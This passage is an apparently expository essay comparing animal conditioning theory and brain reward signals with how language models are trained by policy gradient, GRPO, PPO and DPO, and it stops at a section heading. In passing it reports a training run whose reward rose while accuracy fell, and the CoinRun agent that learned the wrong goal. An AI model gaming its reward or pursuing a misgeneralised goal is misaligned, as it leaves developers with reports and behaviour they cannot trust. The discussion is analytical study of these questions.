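p = 1/(1 + e^−d)

where d is the first score minus the second. The scores start equal, so p is 0.50. When the learner samples the first response, the policy gradient raises its score by α(R − b)(1 − p) and lowers the other score by the same amount.

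With a step size of 0.4 and no baseline, the first reward adds 0.2 to the rewarded response's score and subtracts 0.2 from the other's. The gap between the scores becomes 0.4, which gives the rewarded response a probability of 0.60. A second reward for the same response raises the gap to about 0.72 and the probability to 0.67.

| Rewards so far | Rescorla-Wagner prediction | Policy gradient probability |
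|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Both curves rise and then flatten. The Rescorla-Wagner curve flattens because the learner comes to expect the reward, whereas the policy gradient curve flattens because 1 − p shrinks as the response becomes more likely. That term measures how unexpected the response was, and without a baseline the formula contains no expectation of reward.

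An intervention can distinguish the two. Suppose that after the first trial another cue, such as a light the learner already associates with the reward, fully predicts it. If the learner's choices change only in response to a prediction error, the probability stays at 0.60, because the error is zero. The plain policy gradient still raises it to 0.67.

Developers can remove this difference by training a second network to predict the reward and using its prediction as the baseline b. If the network predicts a reward of 1, the advantage is 0 and the probability stays at 0.60. If the baseline is instead the average reward at the current probability, 0.60, the advantage is 0.40 and the probability rises to about 0.63. All of these are policy gradient methods, so knowing that a system uses one isn't enough to tell whether it learns from surprise about reward.

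Without a baseline, the policy gradient formula more closely resembles the update used in text prediction. Training on text prediction raises the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had given that word. This is the plain policy gradient with a reward of 1, except that a human author chose the word. The update also corrects an error, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. In this respect, text prediction, which involves no reward, is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's rule for conditioning than the simplest form of reward training is.

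### How a reward changes a language model

Reward training of a language model repeats five steps.

1. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers. It draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its current probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A checking program, or a network trained on people's judgments, scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline from each score to get the answer's advantage.
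4. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of each answer.
5. The training program changes all the weights slightly, so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The score in the second step determines what the model learns, even if the developers meant to measure something else. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

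For the third step, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. Its baseline is the average score of the answers to the same prompt. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.25. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the advantages are all zero when every answer in the group gets the same score.

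So a model trained this way learns more from a rare success than from a common one, and nothing when every answer succeeds. This is very like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but the expectation has a different source. An animal's expectation builds up over earlier trials, while the average in GRPO comes from other attempts at the same problem by the same version of the model. A rat can't press the lever four times from exactly the same starting point and then learn from the comparison. The training program also does not need the GRPO average again after the update.

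Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With one correct answer in four, this turns 0.75 into about 1.73 and −0.25 into about −0.58. Wei and colleagues add that all the tokens in an answer share one advantage. So if a correct answer contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the update favors both the mistake and the correction.

The size of the final change differs too. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, halving the prediction error halves the learning. Wei and colleagues point out that popular optimizers, which turn the gradients from backpropagation into weight changes, make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient. The advantages still determine how much each answer counts relative to the others in a batch, but a batch with small advantages does not necessarily produce a small update.

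### Backpropagation

A language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, so engineers cannot test the effect of each one separately. Backpropagation computes all the effects in one backward pass through the network. It uses the chain rule of calculus to find the effect of an early weight, multiplying the effects along the path from that weight to the output.

A network with only two connections illustrates this. An input of 1 passes through a connection with weight 0.5 and then one with weight 2, so the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If this output is the score gap d from the earlier example, the first response has a probability of 0.73. Suppose the network samples that response and receives a reward of 1, with no baseline.

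The procedure works backward from the output, where the push is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. For the second connection, it multiplies this push by the incoming signal, 0.5, to get about 0.13. For the first connection, it multiplies the push by the second connection's weight, 2, and by the input, 1, to get 0.54. With a step size of 0.4, the weights become about 0.72 and 2.05, and the probability of the response rises to 0.81. The first connection changes four times as much as the second, partly because its update is multiplied by the second connection's weight.

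Backpropagation can train a network to predict text, correct errors or learn from reward, so it is not itself a form of reinforcement learning. Only the training signal at the output differs between these uses. In a network with a single layer of connections that learns to reduce its squared error, backpropagation is equivalent to the Widrow-Hoff rule, and so to the Rescorla-Wagner rule of conditioning. In deeper networks, it also determines how to divide credit among connections that affect the output only through other connections, which the laws of conditioning do not cover. Whether the brain has anything equivalent is a question for neuroscience.

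### What developers use now

Before GRPO, the standard method for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the model's probabilities. PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come after each token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO with a critic as the dominant approach, but finds that recent work favors methods without one. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, on the grounds that they use extra memory, complicate the code and make unreliable predictions. Strong results from newer methods with critics have since revived interest in them.

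The choice matters for the comparison with conditioning because the critic introduces the temporal-difference error. PPO has a setting that controls how much it relies on the critic's later predictions. At one extreme, a token's advantage is exactly the temporal-difference error. At the other, it is the reward the answer received minus the critic's prediction at that token. Two models trained with PPO may therefore have learned from quite different errors.

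Even with a critic, the expectation may not belong to the learner as an animal's does. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the critic saw the correct answer and a solution, but the experimenters hid both from the model that had to solve the problem. A rat, by contrast, is assumed to form its own expectations of food, without access to the experimenter's notes.

Wei and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. In the mathematics runs, GRPO caught up with the version of PPO that relied least on the critic once each update used 256 answers, and the two remained level at the largest batches. GRPO overtook the version that relied most on the critic at about 1,000 answers per update. These results illustrate the objection to inferring mechanisms from performance, because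 at large batches a test score would not show whether the model had learned with a critic.

Some methods depart further from conditioning. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO), in which developers collect pairs of replies, record which reply in each pair people preferred, and train the model directly on these pairs with an error-correction formula and no separate reward model. A company could truthfully say that its chatbot learned from human feedback even if it had used no reinforcement learning. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) takes answers from an earlier copy of the model and trains the new copy so that the change in each answer's log-probability matches an estimate of that answer's advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys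 hybrids that combine learning from reward with learning from an example by adding a signal from a teacher model to the GRPO update.

### Does the model receive a reward?

Some AI safety researchers think the word "reward" is misleading for this process. The model writes answers, and separate programs score them and change the weights. In ordinary policy gradient training, the model never receives the score as input. In their view, the model has no memory of its earlier attempts, and training selects behaviors rather than offering the model an incentive. Similarly, a breeder could produce puppies that sit on command by breeding only from dogs that do, without ever giving a dog a treat.

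If this is right, we can't assume that a model trained by reward has reward as its goal. Its training might have favored some other goal, or none. Supporters cite an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which an agent learned on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still went right. Going to the coin and going right had both earned full reward in training, so the reward could not have favored one over the other.

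But the CoinRun result doesn't count against the incentive view, because an animal trained with incentives can also learn the wrong thing. If a dog got biscuits for answering sums by touching a number on the floor, and the answer was always six, it might learn just to touch the six.

The breeding comparison has other problems. A breeder doesn't need to know how genes affect sitting, but a policy gradient method has to calculate how each weight affects the probability of the answer. Breeding also works on a population, while training usually changes one network step by step. Training can only reach networks through a series of these steps, so a network that would score very well may never arise. A closer comparison would be a surgeon who watches a dog's brain while the dog sits, then adjusts the connections that contributed.

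Another objection is that the dog's brain doesn't receive the biscuit either. The biscuit goes to the stomach, while signals from the mouth and nose lead to changes in the brain's connections. If that counts as receiving a reward, it is not obvious why the score that leads to changes in a network's weights shouldn't count too. The best reply is that a dog can also taste the biscuit, remember it and look forward to the next one, and policy gradient training requires none of this. Systems with a critic complicate this reply, because the critic is a component that learns to predict reward, and in some systems it shares weights with the network that acts.

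The claim about where the score goes is correct for GRPO, and it is a good reason not to infer a desire for reward from the use of reward in training. It is a weaker reason to separate AI training from conditioning, because Thorndike also described learning as selecting responses and connecting them with situations. His law of effect does not require the cat to have the food in mind when it claws at the string.

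### Evolution and in-context learning

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent, which changes weights step by step to reduce an error, corresponds to human evolution, while in-context learning, which leaves the weights fixed, corresponds to human learning. On this view, people have been wrong to compare gradient descent with human learning.

Buckman starts from familiar differences between networks and people. Networks need far more text than people do, and their weights stop changing after training. People can also pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but teaching a network a skill by changing its weights takes a large dataset or a lot of trial and error. Training a network on one skill can ruin another, while human skills fade slowly. These differences seem less strange if the weights correspond to what humans inherit.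 Evolution was also slow and used the experience of countless ancestors, while in-context learning, like human learning, is quick and needs few examples.

Buckman adds that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in an evolving trait follows the gradient of fitness. This is true, but it doesn't make evolution a better comparison than conditioning, because the Rescorla-Wagner rule also follows a gradient, that of a squared prediction error. The policy gradient follows the gradient of expected reward. All of them can be described as moving a little in whichever direction helps most, much as the conservation law describes floods, traffic and sediment.

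Buckman acknowledges some difficulties with the proposal. Large language models have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and they are far more capable at the start of a conversation than a newborn is. Their weights also store facts such as the capital of France, which people do not inherit. What a model learns in context is lost with the prompt unless someone saves the text, whereas a person who learns something today may know it for decades. Human learning has the speed of in-context learning and the permanence of training, so neither process is a complete counterpart to it.

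Even so, Buckman's proposal changes what we would have to compare with conditioning. Engineers can write down the rule that trains the weights, but they did not write one for in-context learning, which the trained network does. To find out whether in-context learning resembles conditioning, researchers have to look inside the network, for instance for signals that behave like prediction errors.

### Language, teachers and feedback

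Sutton rejects the comparison between text prediction and animal learning for another reason. He denies that supervised learning occurs in nature. In his view, animals learn which events follow others and what their own actions lead to, but nobody gives them examples of the correct action.

Whether Sutton's objection is right depends on what counts as supervised learning. Mathematically, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is supervised learning, with the event that follows the signal as the correct answer. Sutton's own temporal-difference methods learn predictions from events in a similar way. He objects to training on correct *actions*. Text prediction is hard to classify because the next word is both an event in the training text and something the model will later produce, whereas a dog that learns to predict food does not produce the food.

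The claim is also more plausible for squirrels than for people. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, review evidence that adults sometimes reword a child's incorrect sentence, so the child does get a correct version. Adults also nod, smile or ask what the child meant. These responses are more like a reward because they only indicate how well the child did.

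The same article proposes that reward training on human judgments is a kind of "idealized language feedback". Its main evidence comes from two GPT-3 models, now very old, only one of which had reward training. Each model had to complete phrases such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People sometimes wrongly choose "are" because of the nearby plural. Across nine types of sentence, the accuracy of the model without reward training did not correlate with people's accuracy (−0.04). For the model with reward training, the correlation was 0.86. On sentences like the one about the dog, the reward-trained model was only 28% accurate, compared with 97% for the other model.

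These are preliminary results from one small task, and the two models may have differed in more than reward training. If feedback did cause the change, it made a model more like people by making its grammar worse. But Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think it unlikely that people make these mistakes because of feedback. They suggest that the errors were already in the training text, and that the people who rated replies may have favored some of them without noticing. On their account, the model and people came to make the same mistakes in different ways, and they deny that people and language models learn language in exactly the same way.

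## Can behaviour show that two learners work in the same way?

Learners that follow different rules can behave alike for most of their training. For example, the Rescorla-Wagner rule and the policy gradient both produce learning curves that rise and then flatten. To get evidence about which rule a learner follows, an experimenter has to find a situation in which the competing rules would produce different behavior. Even a complete match in behavior would only make two learners weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

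### Four conditioning effects

Blocking occurs when an animal that already expects an outcome learns little about a new signal for it. The psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the late 1960s. Suppose a tone has come before food so often that an animal fully expects the food. The experimenter then presents a light with the tone before the food, and later tests the light alone. The animal responds weakly to the light, while an animal trained only with the two signals together responds to it much more.

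The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts blocking because all the signals present share one prediction error. If the tone already has a strength of 1, the error is 0 and the light gains nothing. If both signals start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.3, each gains 0.3 on the first trial and eventually reaches 0.5. The rule also predicts partial blocking. Three earlier trials with the tone would raise its strength to 0.66, and the light would then end at about 0.17.

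The rule also predicts extinction, the decline of a learned response when the outcome stops. With no food, R is 0, and the tone's strength falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34 over three trials.

An extinguished response, however, partly returns after a rest. Pavlov saw this spontaneous recovery in his dogs, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict it. Under the rule, a signal's strength changes only on trials when the signal is present, so a strength that has fallen to 0 stays at 0 during the rest. The rule treats extinction as erasing what the animal learned, but the recovery suggests that some of it survived.

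The rule also fails to predict latent inhibition, which is slower learning about a signal that the animal has already met many times without consequence. A new tone starts with a strength of 0, and if no food follows, R is 0 too. The error is therefore 0 on every trial, so the rule predicts that after 50 such trials the tone will be as easy to learn about as a new one. The original rule fixes α, the part of the learning rate that depends on the signal. Letting α shrink as the signal becomes familiar could repair the prediction.

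*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, which Miller, Barnet and Grahame published in 1995, reviews the model's successes and failures. Some of the difficult findings led to rival theories, according to *Theories of Associative Learning* (2001), yet the model grew more popular. Its citations rose from more than 330 in 1981–1985 to more than 480 in 1995–1999. A neural network equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model therefore matches a useful theory of animal learning, but animals differ from that theory in known ways.

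Even blocking has more than one explanation. *Representation-Level & Behavioral-Level Theories of Classical Conditioning* contrasts the Rescorla-Wagner theory with comparator theories, in which the animal does learn about the added light but responds weakly to it in the test because the tone is a better signal. An experimenter could test between them by extinguishing the response to the tone after blocking. A comparator theory predicts that the response to the light will then grow, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves the light's associative strength unchanged.

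### The same effects in AI training

The plain policy gradient, one of the formulas that developers use to train AI systems, also produces blocking, although its update contains no expectation of reward. Suppose a program has learned to press a button with a probability of 0.95 when it detects a tone, and the experimenter then adds a light. With a step size of 0.4, the first rewarded press adds 0.4 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.02 to the light's influence. Without the earlier training, the probability would be 0.5 and the light would gain 0.2, ten times as much. The program learns little about the light because it was already likely to press.

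Extinction distinguishes the methods better. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing when all its answers to a prompt get the same score. If the developers stopped rewarding an answer, the model would therefore keep giving it, while a rat would gradually stop pressing a lever that no longer brought a reward. A model trained with a critic, as in PPO, would behave more like the rat. The critic would still predict a reward, so a score of 0 would produce a negative advantage until its prediction fell to 0.

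| | Animals | Rescorla-Wagner rule | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction when all reward stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spontaneous recovery after a rest | Yes | No | No |
| Latent inhibition | Yes | No | No |

The last column follows from the reward part of the update alone, but developers often add other terms. It also covers only changes to the weights. In-context learning could in principle show any of the four effects, so it needs separate tests. Those tests would have to disguise the experiment, because a language model's training data probably includes textbook descriptions of blocking, and the model might give the expected response for that reason.

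### Rats that came to want salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal's response to a signal depends only on what has followed that signal in the past. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid directly into their mouths. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before a squirt of salt water about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

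The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change.

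A learner that stores only a value for each lever would not do this. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1, which sums up the unpleasant squirts that followed it. The injections do not change this number, so the rat should still turn away. If the salt water is now worth +1, a learning rate of 0.3 would bring the lever's value to −0.4 after one taste and to 0.02 after two. The rat would therefore need two tastes before it found the lever even slightly attractive, but the real rats approached the lever before tasting the salt again.

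When the rats did get salt water later that day, they licked their lips and paws as they did for sugar, but the lever did not become more attractive. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, again without another taste of the strong solution.

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). The formula takes the learned value of a signal and adds the logarithm of κ, a factor that represents the present state of the brain's motivational circuits. If that state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the signal keeps its learned value. If κ is about 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2, which would raise a learned value of −1 to +1. But adding the same amount for every lever would also have made the control lever attractive, so the change must depend on what each lever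 predicted. As Robinson and Berridge conclude, the rats must have remembered the saltiness itself as well as its unpleasantness.

This does not rule out every kind of reinforcement learning. Steve Byrnes, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), argued that the behavior is beyond any system that learns about its reward function only from past rewards, but within reach of one that can consult that function about situations it has not yet met. Byrnes has since replaced the essay because of other mistakes, but this distinction is sound. A robot could record that a lever means salt, read its current need for salt from a gauge, and work out the lever's worth each time it appeared. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents a broadly similar model of the brain, in which needs such as hunger and thirst influence the choice of action. The robot would pass the salt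 test, but this would not show that it works the way a rat's brain does.

Rats don't always adjust so quickly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes's replacement essay, compares the salt result with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats thirsty, with both devices disconnected so that neither gave a reward. Rats favored the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The others pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain. These rats behaved much as a learner with stored values would.

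One of Balleine's experiments produced both patterns in the same animals. The rats had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Byrnes suggests that timing explains much of the difference, since a change in bodily need affects responses to something imminent more than responses to something several steps away. The salt water had arrived at the moment the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for food still had to walk to it. Whether an AI system "learns as a rat does" could therefore depend on which of the rat's responses we compare it with, pressing the lever or opening the flap.

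### Do people learn from reward by reinforcement learning?

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that we understand how humans learn, which comparisons between AI and human learning usually assume. Anne Collins, a psychologist at Berkeley, analyzed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of the datasets, participants saw pictures one at a time and used feedback to learn which of three responses was correct for each. Each block had two to six pictures.

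People made almost no avoidable mistakes with two or three pictures, but improved gradually with more. Researchers had usually explained this by combining two processes. Working memory stores an answer at once, but it holds few answers and soon loses them. A slower reinforcement learning process, which works the same way however many pictures there are, stores a value for each response and updates it using the reward prediction error.

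Collins tested this explanation on the participants' mistakes. Every picture had two wrong responses. If each failure lowers a response's value, a person who has tried one wrong response three times and the other once should be more likely to choose the second one at their next mistake. In small sets, people did avoid the mistakes they had made most. In four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, past failures no longer seemed to affect which mistake people made in those sets. In two datasets, people's late mistakes in large sets tended to repeat the wrong response they had already chosen more often.

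Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning could not reproduce this pattern. Making the slow process ignore failures was not enough, because working memory still steered choices away from past mistakes. Random carelessness could not explain the pattern either, since enough carelessness to produce it would have lowered accuracy far more. The best-fitting model had a slow process, which Collins calls habit-like, that strengthens whatever response the person makes, right or wrong.

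A habit of this kind cannot find the right answer alone. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, it performed at chance no matter how often the better option was rewarded. It became useful once working memory influenced the choices. Suppose working memory leads a person to the right response 60% of the time and to each of two wrong ones 20% of the time. A habit that tracks how often each response occurs will settle at strengths near 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so it will favor the right response even though it doesn't track rewards.

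So a person could repeat what was rewarded even though the slow part of their learning, a habit process, ignores reward. This process also differs from the policy gradient rules used to train AI. After a wrong answer that scores 0, Collins's habit process makes that answer more likely, while the plain policy gradient changes nothing and a version with a positive baseline makes the answer less likely.

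Whether people still count as reinforcement learners depends partly on the definition. The model's working memory uses feedback, and its equations resemble those of a reinforcement learner with a learning rate of 1. Collins says its capacity is too limited for it to count as reinforcement learning. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), a summary of a talk by Collins, adds that it is too forgetful. The two processes together would still qualify under the engineers' broad definition, since they change a person's choices to earn more reward. The results count against the narrower claim that people store a value for each response and correct it using a prediction error.

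They do so mainly for tasks in which each picture has a fixed right answer. Remembering answers is a good strategy there, and other tasks may call more on stored values. The same model also fitted best when feedback was unreliable, but that dataset had only 34 participants. Other papers that use the task still describe the slow process as reinforcement learning, including *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, in which participants took methylphenidate, sulpiride or a placebo. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* identifies reinforcement learning as the process that grows gradually and is unaffected by the number of pictures. A habit would also have both features, so they do not distinguish between the two explanations, and the pattern of mistakes is better evidence.

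Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used a different method to cast doubt on the standard models. They replaced parts of a reinforcement learning model with neural networks, which can learn a wide range of formulas, and fitted the result to a large dataset of human choices. A running prediction of reward, adjusted a little after each outcome, was not enough. The successful versions needed several flexible memory variables that kept detailed information about the past. This result agrees with Collins's conclusion that such predictions leave something out, but it does not show that the missing part is a habit.

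### Pigeons, crows and simple explanations

In other cases, simple association has explained more than researchers expected. Crair describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons got food for pecking at photographs that included a person. They pecked at random at first but learned to pick out the right photographs, even when the person was partly hidden. Ed Wasserman later trained pigeons to detect cancerous tissue in medical images as accurately as experienced doctors. The pigeons' success shows that detecting cancer in these images does not require the reasons a doctor can give for a diagnosis.

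The students who succeeded with Wasserman's striped discs started with one way of learning and finished with another, and afterward they could not easily explain what they had learned. They resembled the pigeons in their final scores but not in their early ones, so neither set of scores alone would show that their way of learning had changed.

The crow study, published in *Current Biology*, reported that crows had used "true statistical inference" and had not relied on simple associative learning. Another group of psychologists then reanalyzed the same results and found that a simple reinforcement learning model could explain them. If a symbol brings food on 70% of trials, repeated correction by prediction error brings its learned value close to 0.7, and a symbol that brings food on 40% of trials ends up near 0.4. A bird that picks the symbol with the higher value will make the same choices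 as one that counts and compares the frequencies.

The reanalysis undermines the claim that the crows must have reasoned statistically. It does not establish that they followed the reinforcement learning model, because a bird that reasoned about frequencies might make the same choices. People who prefer simple explanations of animals may be right to try association first, but its simplicity does not show that the crows used it. Collins's study is a warning, because reinforcement learning models had also fitted human choices well until researchers looked more closely at the mistakes.

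### Centaur and its critics

In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a small number of additional weights on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. The experiments were written as text, with each participant's whole session in a single prompt. Training increased the probability that the model assigned to the choices participants had made.

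Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, focus on one of its tests, the two-step task. A participant chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant chooses one of two aliens, which may give treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

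The task is informative because two ways of learning lead to different choices after a rare flight. Suppose you choose the first rocket, it happens to take you to the second rocket's usual planet, and you find treasure. If you repeat rewarded choices, you will take the first rocket again, but if you use your knowledge of the routes, you will switch to the second. Psychologists call these strategies model-free and model-based, and people use a mixture of them.

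Centaur reproduced the spread of human strategies on this task, from mostly model-free to mostly model-based. It also predicted people's choices in a version that was not in its training data, with magic carpets instead of rockets. Its average negative log-likelihood there was 0.51 (0 is perfect prediction), equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 60%. A standard cognitive model fitted to the rocket version scored 0.61.

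Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur predicts well, but deny that this makes its processing humanlike. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so we should expect it to match them, and many different internal processes could produce that match. To support this, they tested five general-purpose language models that had not been trained on Psych-101. Each model could consult a document about the task while choosing. They sampled 150 responses for each of 300 human decisions to estimate how likely each model was to make the same choice as the human.

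| System | Negative log-likelihood | Equivalent probability of the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document | 0.54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the document | 0.58 | 56% |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick without the current rewards | 0.67 | 51% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The other three models fell between Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. In an approximate statistical test, Centaur did significantly better than every model except Maverick, though this does not show that Centaur and Maverick are equal. Da Pelo and colleagues caution that they estimated the other models' probabilities by repeated sampling, while Centaur's figure came directly from its output probabilities.

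A larger problem is that the document listed which aliens would give treasure on every trial, information that human participants could discover only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's rewards, both Maverick's and GPT-5.1's predictions became little better than guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur when given only the information a participant has. It does support their more general point that a system given the rewards in advance can predict human choices fairly well without learning the task as people do.

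Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar argument about brain recordings. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict activity in people's brains, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues showed language models an example of activity levels in 14 brain regions, then asked them for new levels at each decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's levels had an average correlation of 0.93 with the recordings. The two correlations measure different things, and the models may mostly have copied the stable differences between regions in the example. But the result shows that a high correlation across regions can require little.

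Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur from 0 to 1 for cognitive plausibility. It gets 0.42 overall, with 0.96 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure. It meets one structural requirement, keeping information available during the task. It fails the others because its weights stay fixed during the task, it has no explicit calculation combining routes with planet values, and it lacks the human memory limit of about three or four items.

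The difference in memory limits is clear, but the other two failures are less certain. A network with fixed weights might still update something like a value in its internal activity as it processes the results of earlier trials, and it might combine routes and values without a component labeled for that purpose. Finding out would require looking inside Centaur, which the scoring did not involve. The standard for human learning is also in dispute. The first requirement is based on the assumption that people update values by reward prediction error, but Collins's results suggest they may not, even in a simpler task.

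Centaur's success with the magic carpets is evidence that it learned more than the wording of one experiment, because a program that had memorized phrases about rockets would have failed. But the routes and rewards had the same structure in both versions, so the test does not show what Centaur would do if that structure changed.

### Errors, speed, interference and transfer

Errors are often more informative than accuracy, because two learners can each get 70% of answers right and make completely different mistakes. Matching errors are better evidence of a shared mechanism when the system wasn't trained to produce them. Centaur was trained on human choices, including mistakes, so its humanlike mistakes are weaker evidence about its mechanism than the same mistakes would be in a system not trained on them.

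Speed of learning is useful evidence of how a learner works if we measure it in experiences. Someone who remembers an answer can use it after one trial, whereas a habit needs repetition, and a person who discovers a rule may improve suddenly. Clock time is harder to compare because a computer's speed depends on its hardware. Binz and colleagues instead used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions as a stand-in for time, because people take longer over uncertain choices. Together with differences between participants and experiments, this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in human response times. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the uncertainty comes from the same choice probabilities that Centaur was trained to match, so it provides no independent evidence about how long any process takes.

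Interference tests increase the amount of material a learner must handle, or put other material between learning and testing. In Collins's task, people do worse as the number of pictures grows and when more trials separate two appearances of the same picture. A language model with the whole session in its prompt is not limited to three or four items, as human working memory is. If the model did as well with six pictures as with two, that would be evidence that it doesn't rely on something like human working memory, even if it predicted people's choices well in small sets.

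Transfer tests change the situation after learning and record the learner's first response before any new feedback. This is why the salt experiment was informative. The two-step task would allow a similar test in people and AI systems. After many trials, the experimenter could announce that the two rockets had swapped their usual planets. A learner that uses its knowledge of which rocket usually goes to which planet should switch rockets on the next choice, while one that relies on a stored value for each rocket should keep its old preference until new results begin to change it.

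## Does the brain use the algorithms that engineers use?

The best evidence that brains and some AI systems share a learning rule comes from recordings of single nerve cells. Certain cells in the monkey brain respond to rewards in much the same way as the temporal-difference error, which is the moment-to-moment prediction error in many game-playing programs. Sutton and Barto based the temporal-difference rule partly on how animals behave, but not on these cells, so they did not design it to match the cells' activity.

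### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Dopamine neurons lie mostly in two small regions of the midbrain and release dopamine in the striatum and the frontal cortex, among other places. By the 1990s researchers had several reasons to link these neurons with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong the effects of dopamine. Rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, often choosing this over food, and animals given drugs that block dopamine are slower to learn to press a bar for food.

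*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a reward, such as a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days, they fired at the light instead, and the reward no longer changed their firing. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, their firing rate dropped below its usual level at exactly the time the reward would have come. That was more than a second after the light, and no other signal marked the moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the reward was due.

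A signal for reward itself would have continued to occur when the juice arrived, and a signal for surprise would have risen when the expected juice did not come. The temporal-difference error matches the observed pattern. If later rewards count fully, this error is the reward plus the change in expected reward.

| Event | Reward | Change in expected reward | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
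| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | +1 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice when expected | 1 | −1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice when expected | 0 | −1 | −1 | Dip |

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can also explain the responses to the juice and to its absence, but it treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot explain the burst at the light. In a later task, monkeys went through several steps with a different chance of reward at each. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that the responses rose and fell with the size of the temporal-difference error from step to step. This matches the temporal-difference algorithm more closely than a burst or a dip alone does.

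The match was incomplete. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in this way. They also fired at new objects for the first few presentations, and they mostly ignored unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to use the error: a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a way to deliver the result to the connections that make the prediction. The wiring of the dopamine system seemed suitable, since inputs from many regions converge on these neurons and their outputs spread widely. The model also needed a record of how long ago the light had come on, and neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how the brain might keep one.

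### Stimulating and silencing the neurons

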